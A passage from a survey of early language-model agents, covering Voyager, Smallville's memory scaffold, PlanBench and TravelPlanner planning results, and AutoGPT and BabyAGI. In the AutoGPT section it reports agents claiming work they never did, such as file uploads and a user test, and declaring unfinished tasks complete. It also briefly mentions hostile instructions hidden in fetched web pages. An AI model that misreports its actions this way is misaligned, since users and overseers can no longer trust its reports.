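No existing language model agent could play Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, an open-source program that splits a goal into subgoals. Each agent played three times. The table shows the number of rounds, up to a limit of 160. A round is one request to the model for code.

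| Agent | Different items per run | Rounds to a wooden tool | Rounds to an iron tool | Runs reaching a diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 on average | 6 | 21 | 1 of 3 |
| AutoGPT | 11 to 25 | 92 | 135 | 0 of 3 |
| Reflexion | 5 | never | never | 0 of 3 |
| ReAct | 2 to 4 | never | never | 0 of 3 |

Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT, and its worst run found far more than AutoGPT's best. The claim that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster is less reliable. It compares averages of 92 and 6 rounds, but AutoGPT's average has a spread of ±72 over three runs. The appendix shows that one AutoGPT run collected no wooden tool, although the results list wooden, stone and iron tools for all three. AutoGPT's figure for iron tools is 135 ± 103, and if the second number is a standard deviation, three runs that stopped at 160 rounds could not have produced it. One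 very slow run, apparently continued past that limit, probably accounts for much of the 15.3 ratio.

The results for ReAct and Reflexion are weak evidence about either method in general. Both agents' only instruction was to explore the world and get as many items as possible, whereas Voyager's agent received a specific task each time. The adapted version of ReAct did not receive error messages. Reflexion never made a tool despite having the same feedback and self-check as Voyager, but it lacked Voyager's task proposals and skill library.

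Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new world with no items and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds.

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 |
| Voyager without its skill library | 11 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | 4 |
| AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion | 0 each |

The skill library reduced the average number of rounds Voyager needed from 26 to 36 down to 18 to 21, depending on the task. But Voyager completed nearly all the tasks without the library, while AutoGPT completed only a third of them with it. The feedback and self-check seem to have mattered more than the library, at least for tasks of this length. In the long exploration runs, however, Voyager without the library tended to stop finding new items in the later stages.

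### Voyager's ablations and the help it received

The ablations support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues chose tasks at random from a list of 101 items, the number of items found fell by 93%, largely because the agent was given tasks before it had the materials or tools for them. Any sensible order would have done better, so the figure exaggerates the value of GPT-4's proposals. A fixed list of ten steps leading to a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, but such a list is poorly suited to collecting many different items.

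Removing the self-check cut the number of items by 73%. Without it, the agent spent four rounds on every task even when the first program worked, which limited it to 40 tasks in 160 rounds. So some of the loss came from wasted rounds rather than undetected failures.

Voyager also had a lot of help with the game itself. Its programs could call ready-made functions for walking to a place, crafting an item or killing an animal. One function found and collected blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the agent. The agent read the names of nearby objects as text instead of interpreting the screen. If it died, it came back to life with all its possessions, which spared it one of the main setbacks in ordinary play.

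GPT-4 already knew a great deal about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues found that supplying pages from a Minecraft wiki was optional because even GPT-3.5 understood the game well. GPT-4 still sometimes made mistakes, such as proposing a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, or using cobblestone as fuel. Voyager found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead of GPT-4, which makes the choice of model one of the most important parts of the system.

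Voyager is therefore good evidence that an agent can turn what a model knows into working code and reuse that code, but much weaker evidence that an agent can learn an unfamiliar world from experience. Voyager also avoided building tasks because it could not see whether a structure looked right. It built a house only when people criticised its work or broke the job into steps. *VoyagerVision* (2025) added vision to the system.

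### A memory for simulated people

Voyager retrieves skills by their relevance to the task. A character in a story also needs to remember recent and important events. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, April 2023) describes a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants, all run by ChatGPT. The inhabitants had jobs, friends and daily routines, but no task to complete or fail.

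The scaffold records everything a character perceives as a sentence with a time attached, such as "The refrigerator is empty". After two days the record is too long for the context window, so the scaffold scores every memory and puts only the best ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.995 for every hour in the game since the scaffold last retrieved the memory.
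- Importance is ChatGPT's own rating of the event from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking someone out on a date gets 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between vectors for the memory and for the current situation.

Before adding these numbers, the scaffold rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose someone asks Isabella, who runs the café, about her plans for Valentine's Day, and she has three memories. With invented ratings, the rescaled scores might be:

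| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out pastries, 1 hour ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding the refrigerator empty, 5 hours ago | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| Discussing a party, 20 hours ago | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The conversation about the party ranks first although it is the oldest memory. Its recency was still 0.90 before rescaling, so rescaling greatly enlarges small differences in age.

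### Reflection and planning in Smallville

The agents in Generative Agents reflect when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, rather than in response to failure. They did this two or three times a day. ChatGPT reads an agent's last 100 memories and suggests three questions about them. The scaffold retrieves memories for each question, and ChatGPT writes conclusions that cite the memories behind them. The conclusions are stored as memories too, so later reflections can build on them.

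For example, a student called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only his observations to go on, he chose his neighbour Wolfgang, because he ran into him most often. When he also had reflections, including the conclusion that he was passionate about research, he chose Maria, who shared that interest.

Planning keeps a character from repeating itself. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Each morning ChatGPT writes a plan of five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and then into periods of 5 to 15 minutes. At every step in the game, it decides whether the character should react to something new, and if so, it rewrites the rest of the plan.

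### How believable the characters were

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days in the game, asking, for example, what they would do if their breakfast was burning. One hundred people watched replays of a character's life and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those used in chess.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
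|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| No reflections | 26.9 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.6 |
| People hired online to play the character | 23.0 |
| No memories of any kind | 21.2 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Observations, plans and reflections each made the answers more believable. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the people were not actors or writers and Park and colleagues meant the human answers only as a basic standard.

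Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom rows as eight standard deviations. In this rating system, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more rankings are added. A gap that large therefore shows that the order is reliable, but it doesn't show how strongly people preferred one set of answers to the other.

The ablations also tested only the interviews. Every version answered from memories that the full system had gathered, so the experiment does not show how characters would have behaved over two days without plans or reflections. A believable answer is also not necessarily correct or useful. One character said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

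### The Valentine's Day party

The closest thing to a task in Smallville was Isabella's party. Park and colleagues gave her the intention of holding it at her café and did not intervene after that. She invited people and decorated the café, and the news spread to 12 other characters. Five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had never put it in their plans.

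The party is often cited as a success, and it makes a good story because five guests arrived at the same place and time without being scripted to do so. But it is weak evidence of coordination, since it was a single party with no baseline, and four other guests intended to come but never put it in their plans.

Retrieval caused some of the stranger errors. When asked about the party, Tom was not sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there, because the scaffold had retrieved one memory and missed the other. As characters learned about more places, they made odder choices, and several began going to the bar for lunch. They were also too agreeable. Isabella accepted so many suggestions for her party that she eventually said she was interested in English literature. Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars in model use.

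### Memory in later agents

Larger context windows have made the original problem less severe, but they have not replaced these methods. Van Duijn and colleagues divide the memory of current agents into fine-tuning, long context windows with compression, and explicit memory management. They still list memory and self-reflection among the topics for future work. Reflexion's notes, Voyager's library and Smallville's diaries are early examples of explicit memory management.

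Reflexion remains in use with few changes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combines ReAct with an evaluator and written notes, of which it keeps at most three in memory. Its evaluator gives a score after every action, whereas Shinn and colleagues' agent wrote a note only after a whole attempt had failed, then started again in a reset room. Checking each action suits a real home because nobody can reset it after a mistake.

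## Planning problems with checkable answers

Reflexion and Voyager did best when something outside the language model reported whether an attempt had worked. In classical planning, a branch of AI research, a program can check whether a plan works before anyone carries it out. Starting in 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University used classical planning problems to test whether language models can plan.

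### A problem with three blocks

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time.

The state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "C is on A", "B is clear" (nothing is on top of it) and "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can do it, and effects, which are the facts the action adds to the state or removes from it.

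| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

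In symbols, an action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where pre(a) is the set of preconditions, and add(a) and del(a) are the facts added and removed. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

The plan that works is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. A plausible alternative is to reverse the last two moves, which still covers both parts of the goal but fails because the hand cannot pick up B while A is on it.

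A checker called VAL goes through a plan action by action and reports any precondition or goal that the plan fails to meet. Human readers are more lenient. In the VirtualHome study, they approved most of GPT-3's household plans, although few could be executed. However, VAL accepts plans that are longer than necessary, and its results depend on an accurate description of the actions.

### GPT-4 on PlanBench

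*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains about 26,250 prompts that test planning and related skills. The main set has 600 problems from Blocksworld, the domain in the example above, with three to five blocks each. Every prompt explains the permitted actions and their preconditions. A second domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck and plane.

Both domains also come in renamed versions. In one renamed Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Another replaces the names with random strings. The problems are otherwise identical, and a conventional planning program solves them just as easily.

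Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, report these percentages of valid plans:

| Problems | GPT-3.5, one worked example | GPT-4, one worked example | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6.1 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 14.0 | 7.5 | not tested |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 0 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
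| Blocksworld, random names | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | not tested |

The paper's often-quoted average of about 12% for GPT-4 includes the renamed problems. Many of GPT-4's failed plans were not close to correct. About 39% of its Blocksworld plans missed the goal even when the checker ignored all preconditions and all facts that actions remove. Of 50 people who each tried one ordinary Blocksworld problem, 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

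Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved more than five times as many Blocksworld problems as GPT-3.5, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems raised GPT-3's score from 1% to about 20%. They concluded that neither the choice of model nor fine-tuning made much difference, but these results suggest that both did. The scores were still low, but they were already rising quickly.

### Whether the models recalled plans or searched for them

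Because GPT-4 did worse on renamed problems, Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that it succeeded by matching familiar patterns. They argued that reasoning from the stated rules should still work when the names change. Other PlanBench results fit this view. To search for a plan, a model must predict what each action would do, and GPT-4 correctly predicted the outcome of a sequence of actions only 31.8% of the time.

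Unfamiliar vocabulary alone does not seem to explain the fall either. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, told GPT-4 what each misleading name stood for, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. However, GPT-4 then had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back, and could have made a mistake at any stage.

The fall shows that GPT-4 relied on what the words mean, but not that it recalled finished plans. People also rely on meaning when they plan, for example by knowing that a covered block cannot be lifted. The study did not test people on the renamed problems, so nobody knows how far their 78% would have dropped.

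A more recent experiment suggests that renaming makes the rules themselves harder to apply. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in Blocksworld a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, and the decline came entirely from badly formed commands and actions whose preconditions were not met.

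### Letting programs check the plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which a language model suggests a plan and one or more checkers test it. If a checker finds a fault, the scaffold puts the error into a new prompt and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only when every checker of hard requirements accepts it. Any released plan is therefore correct according to those checkers, but the system may never find one.

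This gives the model a larger role than it had in LLM+P in 2023, where it only translated the problem for a conventional planner. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that models contain a great deal of information about what people do in everyday situations, and that their suggestions can help even when nobody has written a complete formal description of the problem. Models can also help write the checkers.

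In an early test, GPT-4 retried 50 problems it had failed in each domain, with VAL's error messages and up to 15 further attempts. It solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the Logistics ones. If those 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of the full set. With misleading names, it solved only 10% of the failed problems, because GPT-4 still has to come up with a correct plan before a checker can accept it.

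The experiment did not test GPT-4 retrying without the error messages, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts, as it did in Reflexion's programming tests. A separate result is better evidence that GPT-4's faulty plans contained something useful. A conventional planner that repairs a draft plan needed an average of 8.9 search steps when starting from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. With misleading names, starting from GPT-4's drafts was no better than starting from an empty plan.

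### Acting without a complete plan

The case for agents like ReAct is that they can correct course after seeing the result of each action, so they don't need a complete plan in advance. PlanBench's main test required GPT-4 to write the whole plan before learning whether any step worked. Blocksworld would suit a step-by-step agent, because the hand can always take a wrong tower apart.

Inner Monologue provides the best evidence for this position from a physical robot, since reports of what had happened nearly doubled the kitchen robot's success rate. PlanBench offers weaker support. When an unexpected event interrupted a Blocksworld plan, GPT-4 successfully replanned from the new state 48.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% when planning from the start. The interrupted problems may have been easier, though, because part of the plan had already been carried out.

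Kambhampati and colleagues reply that builders of agents confuse acting with planning. A model may be able to call a service but not to choose a series of calls that reaches the goal. They add that agents have succeeded mainly where the parts of a goal hardly interfere with each other or mistakes are easy to undo. ALFWorld fits this description. A fixed routine can solve all its unseen games, and GPT models did better on it when the altered ReAct prompts put all the thoughts at the start.

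Feedback helps much less when a mistake is permanent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out, so an agent that discovers the mistake afterwards can no longer solve the puzzle.

### TravelPlanner

Planning a holiday combines both difficulties, because the agent must collect information as it goes and the choices affect one another. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and provides agents with six search tools covering flights, hotels, restaurants and so on. An itinerary must satisfy the user's requirements, such as a budget or a room that allows pets, and eight rules that the researchers regard as common sense, including one against eating at the same restaurant twice.

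GPT-4-Turbo used ReAct's loop to collect information and delivered an itinerary for 93.1% of the 1,000 test requests. Only six itineraries, or 0.6% of requests, met every condition. The other four models tested this way produced none that did.

These agents often repeated an action even after feedback showed that it was invalid or had returned nothing. One agent kept searching for flights on dates outside 2022, the only year the database covered. Uncorrected invalid actions accounted for 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's tool-use errors, and repetitive loops for another 6%.

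Planning was hard even when the model didn't have to search for information. When Xie and colleagues supplied the destinations and all the necessary information, GPT-4-Turbo's plans still met every condition only 4.4% of the time. It did worst on conditions that depend on the whole trip. Its plans stayed within budget in 25% to 37% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the request, and met the hotels' minimum stays in about a third.

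The scoring also magnifies small error rates. In the version with all the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo followed the common-sense rules 80.6% of the time. If it followed each of the eight rules independently at that rate, it would follow all of them in about 18% of itineraries (0.806⁸), compared with the actual figure of 15.2%.

The 0.6% success rate may therefore understate how many of the itineraries were useful. Some travellers would happily return to a good restaurant, and Xie and colleagues deliberately set tight budgets, based on the cost of itineraries that people had written. They also give no success rate for people. But many of the violations, such as a missing hotel or an invented flight, would ruin a real trip.

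### Reasoning models on the same problems

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on the 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. No earlier model had reached 5% on the problems with misleading names without a chain of thought or other help.

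o1-preview still solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps each. When the researchers made 100 goals impossible, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. It cost about 42 dollars per 100 problems, compared with 1.80 dollars for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in a fraction of a second each.

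Checkers helped o1-preview even more than they had helped GPT-4. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a checker sent o1-preview's errors back to it for up to ten rounds, the model's score rose from 23.6% to 98.2% on the larger Blocksworld problems and from 12.7% to 43.6% on Sokoban.

On TravelPlanner, o1-preview scored 10% alone and 65% with checkers. It received all the travel information in advance, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 4.4% under the same conditions, so the better model alone roughly doubled the score and the checkers produced most of the rise. Albayaydh and colleagues instead present the o1-preview figures as progress from GPT-4's 0.6%, which is not a fair comparison because GPT-4 did not receive the information in advance.

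More recent models have nearly solved PlanBench's original problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics, with little difference between the sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the paper's additional agents, so success still depends on the model.

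Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
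|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

These results overturn the 2023 conclusion that language models cannot produce correct plans by themselves. The claim that models fail when the names in a problem are meaningless is also no longer true of the best ones, although GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems in that case.

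Recall of familiar problems does not explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, but never the other four. In each group of four, it solved seven fewer problems than it had with ordinary names, so recognising a domain gave it no visible advantage.

However, it did not always search for a plan. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, a well-known method that works for any arrangement and involves little search. The model still had to apply the method correctly over a long series of moves, which takes more than recalling a finished plan.

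Kambhampati and colleagues had also argued that a model that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They acknowledged that writing out a chain of thought changes the problem. Reasoning models do this, and they write more for harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random.

The argument for using checkers has held up better, because no model is guaranteed to produce a valid plan. Conventional planners are also still far cheaper to run on problems already described formally, and they do clearly better when the plan must be as short as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the best conventional planner solved 34.

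Smaller models have improved unevenly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made models better at judging whether an action is possible and whether a plan reaches its goal, which weakens the earlier claim that models cannot check plans. Neither helped much with working out which facts and actions can ever be reached from a given state.

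Satisfying many conditions at once also remains difficult. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met 92% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63% of tasks. That is still far better than GPT-4 did on TravelPlanner.

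## Open-source releases and user reports: AutoGPT and BabyAGI

People gave AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the best-known agents of spring 2023, goals such as running a business. No program could check these goals the way it can check each step of a plan for stacking blocks. The agents' creators published almost no measurements, so most of the evidence comes from their documentation, user reports, and one set of outside tests on WebShop and ALFWorld.

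### Two releases within a week

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, described how both projects began. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the project's README, its introductory page, Richards described Auto-GPT (as the name was then spelled) as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Later in April, the README included a promise that Auto-GPT would achieve "whatever goal you set".

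Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had a similar idea. People were asking ChatGPT to act as the co-founder of a startup, and Nakajima wanted to automate the entire company. The name BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, came from a friend who saw the prototype on Twitter. Nakajima realised only afterwards that the program would work better as an agent for general tasks than as a company founder. According to noze's *BabyAGI*, the code came out on 3 April and was about 100 lines of Python. Kahn attributes its popularity partly to this simplicity.

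### Stars and users

AutoGPT collected 44,000 GitHub stars in seven days, according to Xiao's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023). A star is a one-click bookmark, whereas running AutoGPT required a user to install it from the command line, pay OpenAI for every call to the model, and, at first, open an account with the database company Pinecone. Many people could not yet use GPT-4, so Richards included a mode that ran on GPT-3.5 alone.

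In April 2024, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed 161,310 stars and 42,098 forks (copies of the code under users' own accounts) for AutoGPT. Yet most people had abandoned both AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's article *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025). Stars stay in the total unless users remove them, so the total shows how many people were once interested in the program, but not how many ran it or found it useful.

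Kahn mentions users who posted videos of BabyAGI finding sales prospects, and others who had AutoGPT research products or prepare for podcasts. But people choose which sessions to post, so these examples don't show how often the programs failed. In AutoGPT's README, Richards warned that it might do badly in complex business situations and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

### One step of AutoGPT

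The user gives the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. AutoGPT then repeats these steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model the role, the goals, the permitted commands and relevant parts of the record so far.
2. The model replies in JSON, with its thoughts in four fields and one command.
3. The scaffold displays the reply and asks the user for approval.
4. The scaffold executes the command, which might search the web, read or write a file, run code, generate an image or start another agent.
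5. The scaffold stores the result in memory and begins the next step.

Xiao printed one step from an agent called VueGPT, whose goal was to build a to-do list website with Vue, a programming framework. In shortened form, the reply was:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | Check for updates to Vue, then create the website |
| Reasoning | The latest stable version has the newest features and fixes |
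| Plan | Check for updates, install any, then build the site |
| Criticism | None |
| Command | Search Google for "VueJS latest version update" |

Before AutoGPT ran a command, the user could type "y" to approve it, "y" with a number to approve that many steps in advance, "n" to quit, or a comment for the agent. In continuous mode, AutoGPT ran commands without asking. Richards advised against this mode because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not have allowed. Web pages that the agent fetched could also contain hostile instructions. OpenAI later warned of this risk when it introduced function calling.

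AutoGPT's loop is close to ReAct's. *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, a post by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, notes that AutoGPT also chooses one action at a time. The main differences it lists are AutoGPT's longer, more open-ended goals and its memory. A ReAct agent keeps every step in its prompt, but a run of hundreds of steps would not fit in GPT-4's context window, so AutoGPT retrieved only the steps that seemed relevant.

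### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI starts with an objective and one task, and keeps a list of tasks that the model rewrites as it goes. Nakajima published a description of the design, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which GPT-4 had written from the code. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe the same cycle of creating, executing and prioritising tasks. If the objective were a meal plan for the week, it might go as follows:

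1. The scaffold takes the first task from the list, such as "Research healthy meal plans".
2. The model receives the task, the objective and the results of related earlier tasks, and writes a result.
3. The scaffold stores the result in a database.
4. The model reads the result and proposes new tasks, such as "Write a shopping list".
5. The model puts the whole list in order of priority, and the scaffold returns to the first step.

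In Nakajima's original version, the second step produced only text. The model could write a paragraph that looked like research on meal plans without having searched for anything. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes the program as one that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers, including those at LangChain, soon made versions with real tools.

LangChain's developers had noticed that ReAct-style agents sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps, and their intuition was that BabyAGI's task list might help an agent keep track of its progress. The list could also make an agent lose track, because the model could rewrite it after every task. The cycle has no step that determines whether the objective is complete, and Packt calls it an endless loop.

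### What became of the vector databases

Both programs originally kept their memories in Pinecone, a vector database, and retrieved them much as Smallville's scaffold did, but by relevance alone.

Xiao, writing on the blog of the search company Jina AI, called AutoGPT's vector database overkill. Vector databases are useful for searching millions of entries quickly, but an AutoGPT run rarely produced as many as 10,000. An ordinary program can compare a new vector with all 10,000 in less than a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. A faster search would therefore have made almost no difference to the user.

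AutoGPT's developers soon made the database optional. An early release let users choose among the databases Pinecone and Redis, a local file, and no memory. The developers later removed support for Pinecone, Redis and two other databases, and kept a plain JSON file. AutoGPT's *Memory* says changes to the memory system had made the databases incompatible. The removal therefore shows that AutoGPT could run without them, but is not direct evidence that they were useless. BabyAGI kept a vector database but replaced Pinecone with Chroma or Weaviate, according to Packt.

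### A fortnight with both programs

The most detailed hands-on account is Avram Piltch's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* in Tom's Hardware, which describes about two weeks of testing in April 2023. In the most successful AutoGPT session, Piltch asked it to design a three-page website for a fictional company, with a privacy policy saying that the company did not collect or sell any user data. Piltch also listed stopping as a goal, in case the agent carried on indefinitely.

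AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce three HTML files. But the privacy policy said the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, the opposite of what Piltch had asked for, and the home page described a team of experienced developers that did not exist. The agent also planned to upload the files to a web server. It had no login details and, as far as Piltch knew, no command for uploading, but it later referred to its successful file transfers.

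Another task was to write a tutorial on customising the Windows 11 Start menu. After writing a first draft, AutoGPT proposed testing it on a group of users, and Piltch approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback, although it had no way to contact anyone. The text had barely changed and still put the Start button in the wrong corner of the screen.

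These failures differ from ReAct's repeated commands. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when a command fails, but nothing in AutoGPT's loop indicated that the user test had not taken place. The criticism field did not provide this feedback, because the same model wrote it without any new information. In the website session, the field contained a reminder that the privacy policy had to be absolutely accurate.

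BabyAGI failed differently, by repeatedly restarting its task. When Piltch asked for five Windows 11 tutorials, it listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, then changed the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It was still finding new topics when Piltch stopped it. The tutorials were slightly more accurate than AutoGPT's, but the agent seemed to have no memory of what it had just done. Storing results in a database does not help if the scaffold retrieves the wrong ones or the model doesn't use them.

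Piltch concluded that neither program did any practical task well, but that both had potential. AutoGPT's approval prompt accepted comments at every step, so Piltch overstated the problem in writing that users had no chance to correct an agent before it finished. Piltch was right that the agent never asked for missing details, which a human web designer would have done.

In *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, Fernando Borretti describes three similar patterns in the transcripts of failed agents: the agent repeatedly returns to the same goals, keeps postponing the work by creating a subtask that amounts to "do the work", or wanders from one vague goal to another. BabyAGI's tutorials fit the first pattern. Xiao also cites users whose agents were still looping after running all night. None of these accounts includes a success rate.

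### What a run cost

Xiao estimated the cost of a step by assuming that it filled GPT-4's context window of 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 in the prompt and 1,600 in the reply. At OpenAI's prices, this came to

6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288

At 50 steps, which Xiao considered typical for a small task, the total was $14.40.

This figure is closer to a maximum than an average, because not every step fills the context window. Richards wrote that a full day of developing AutoGPT could cost as much as 20 dollars, which would pay for only 69 of Xiao's steps. Piltch found that a single request might cost less than a cent. The cost depended on the model, the length of the prompt and, above all, how long the agent ran.

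A loop could therefore waste money as well as time. Analytics India Magazine quoted a user who had spent $10 for nothing. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of these programs. He also thought more capable versions could be hard to control.

### A test on shopping and household games

In June 2023 Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, reported results for AutoGPT on WebShop and ALFWorld. (Hui Yang, the first author, is not the Yang of the HotpotQA paper.) They entered each shopping request or household task as AutoGPT's goal and turned each permitted action into a command. For comparison they used imitation learners, smaller models trained to copy successful behaviour. The success rates, in per cent, were:

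| Agent | WebShop, 50 requests | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation learner | 22.7 | 30.6 |

On WebShop, the evidence does not support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that AutoGPT with GPT-4 outperformed the trained agents. AutoGPT bought the right item for 12 of 50 requests (24%) in a single run, while the imitation learner averaged about 11. AutoGPT's lead was 1.3 percentage points, and the standard error of its score is about six points.

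The conditions were also unequal. The imitation learner could take 100 steps and use product images, while AutoGPT had 20 steps and no images. But AutoGPT's average WebShop score, which includes partial credit, was 46.1, compared with 57.7 for the imitation learner.

AutoGPT scored lower on this measure partly because it bought nothing for 32% of the requests. When it did buy, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the imitation learner, which always made a purchase. Yang and colleagues argue that a real shopper would rather have no item than the wrong one. That is reasonable, but they do not report how many of the requests without a purchase were AutoGPT's choice and how many were because it ran out of steps.

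The ALFWorld result is much stronger. GPT-4 in AutoGPT completed 65 games and the imitation learner completed 41, even though AutoGPT was limited to 35 steps per game and the imitation learner was allowed 50. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-3 had completed 78.4% of the same games with ReAct's prompts, which included solved games to imitate, so AutoGPT's more elaborate scaffold did not make up for the lack of such examples.

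AutoGPT's performance depended heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-3.5, it treated about 87% of the ALFWorld games as complete but had succeeded in only 7.5%. An agent that wrongly treats a task as complete stops working on it, much as Piltch's agent did not look for real test users. Vicuna scored zero on WebShop because it could not write replies in the required format.

AutoGPT did poorly when Yang and colleagues only described the commands, so they added one to three examples of how to use them. They do not report the scores without examples. Their results therefore come from a version adapted to each test, whereas an ordinary user typed in a goal and relied on the built-in instructions. Both tests also have clear goals and a short list of permitted actions. GAIA, an independent benchmark from later in 2023, tested AutoGPT on more open questions.

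### Second opinions

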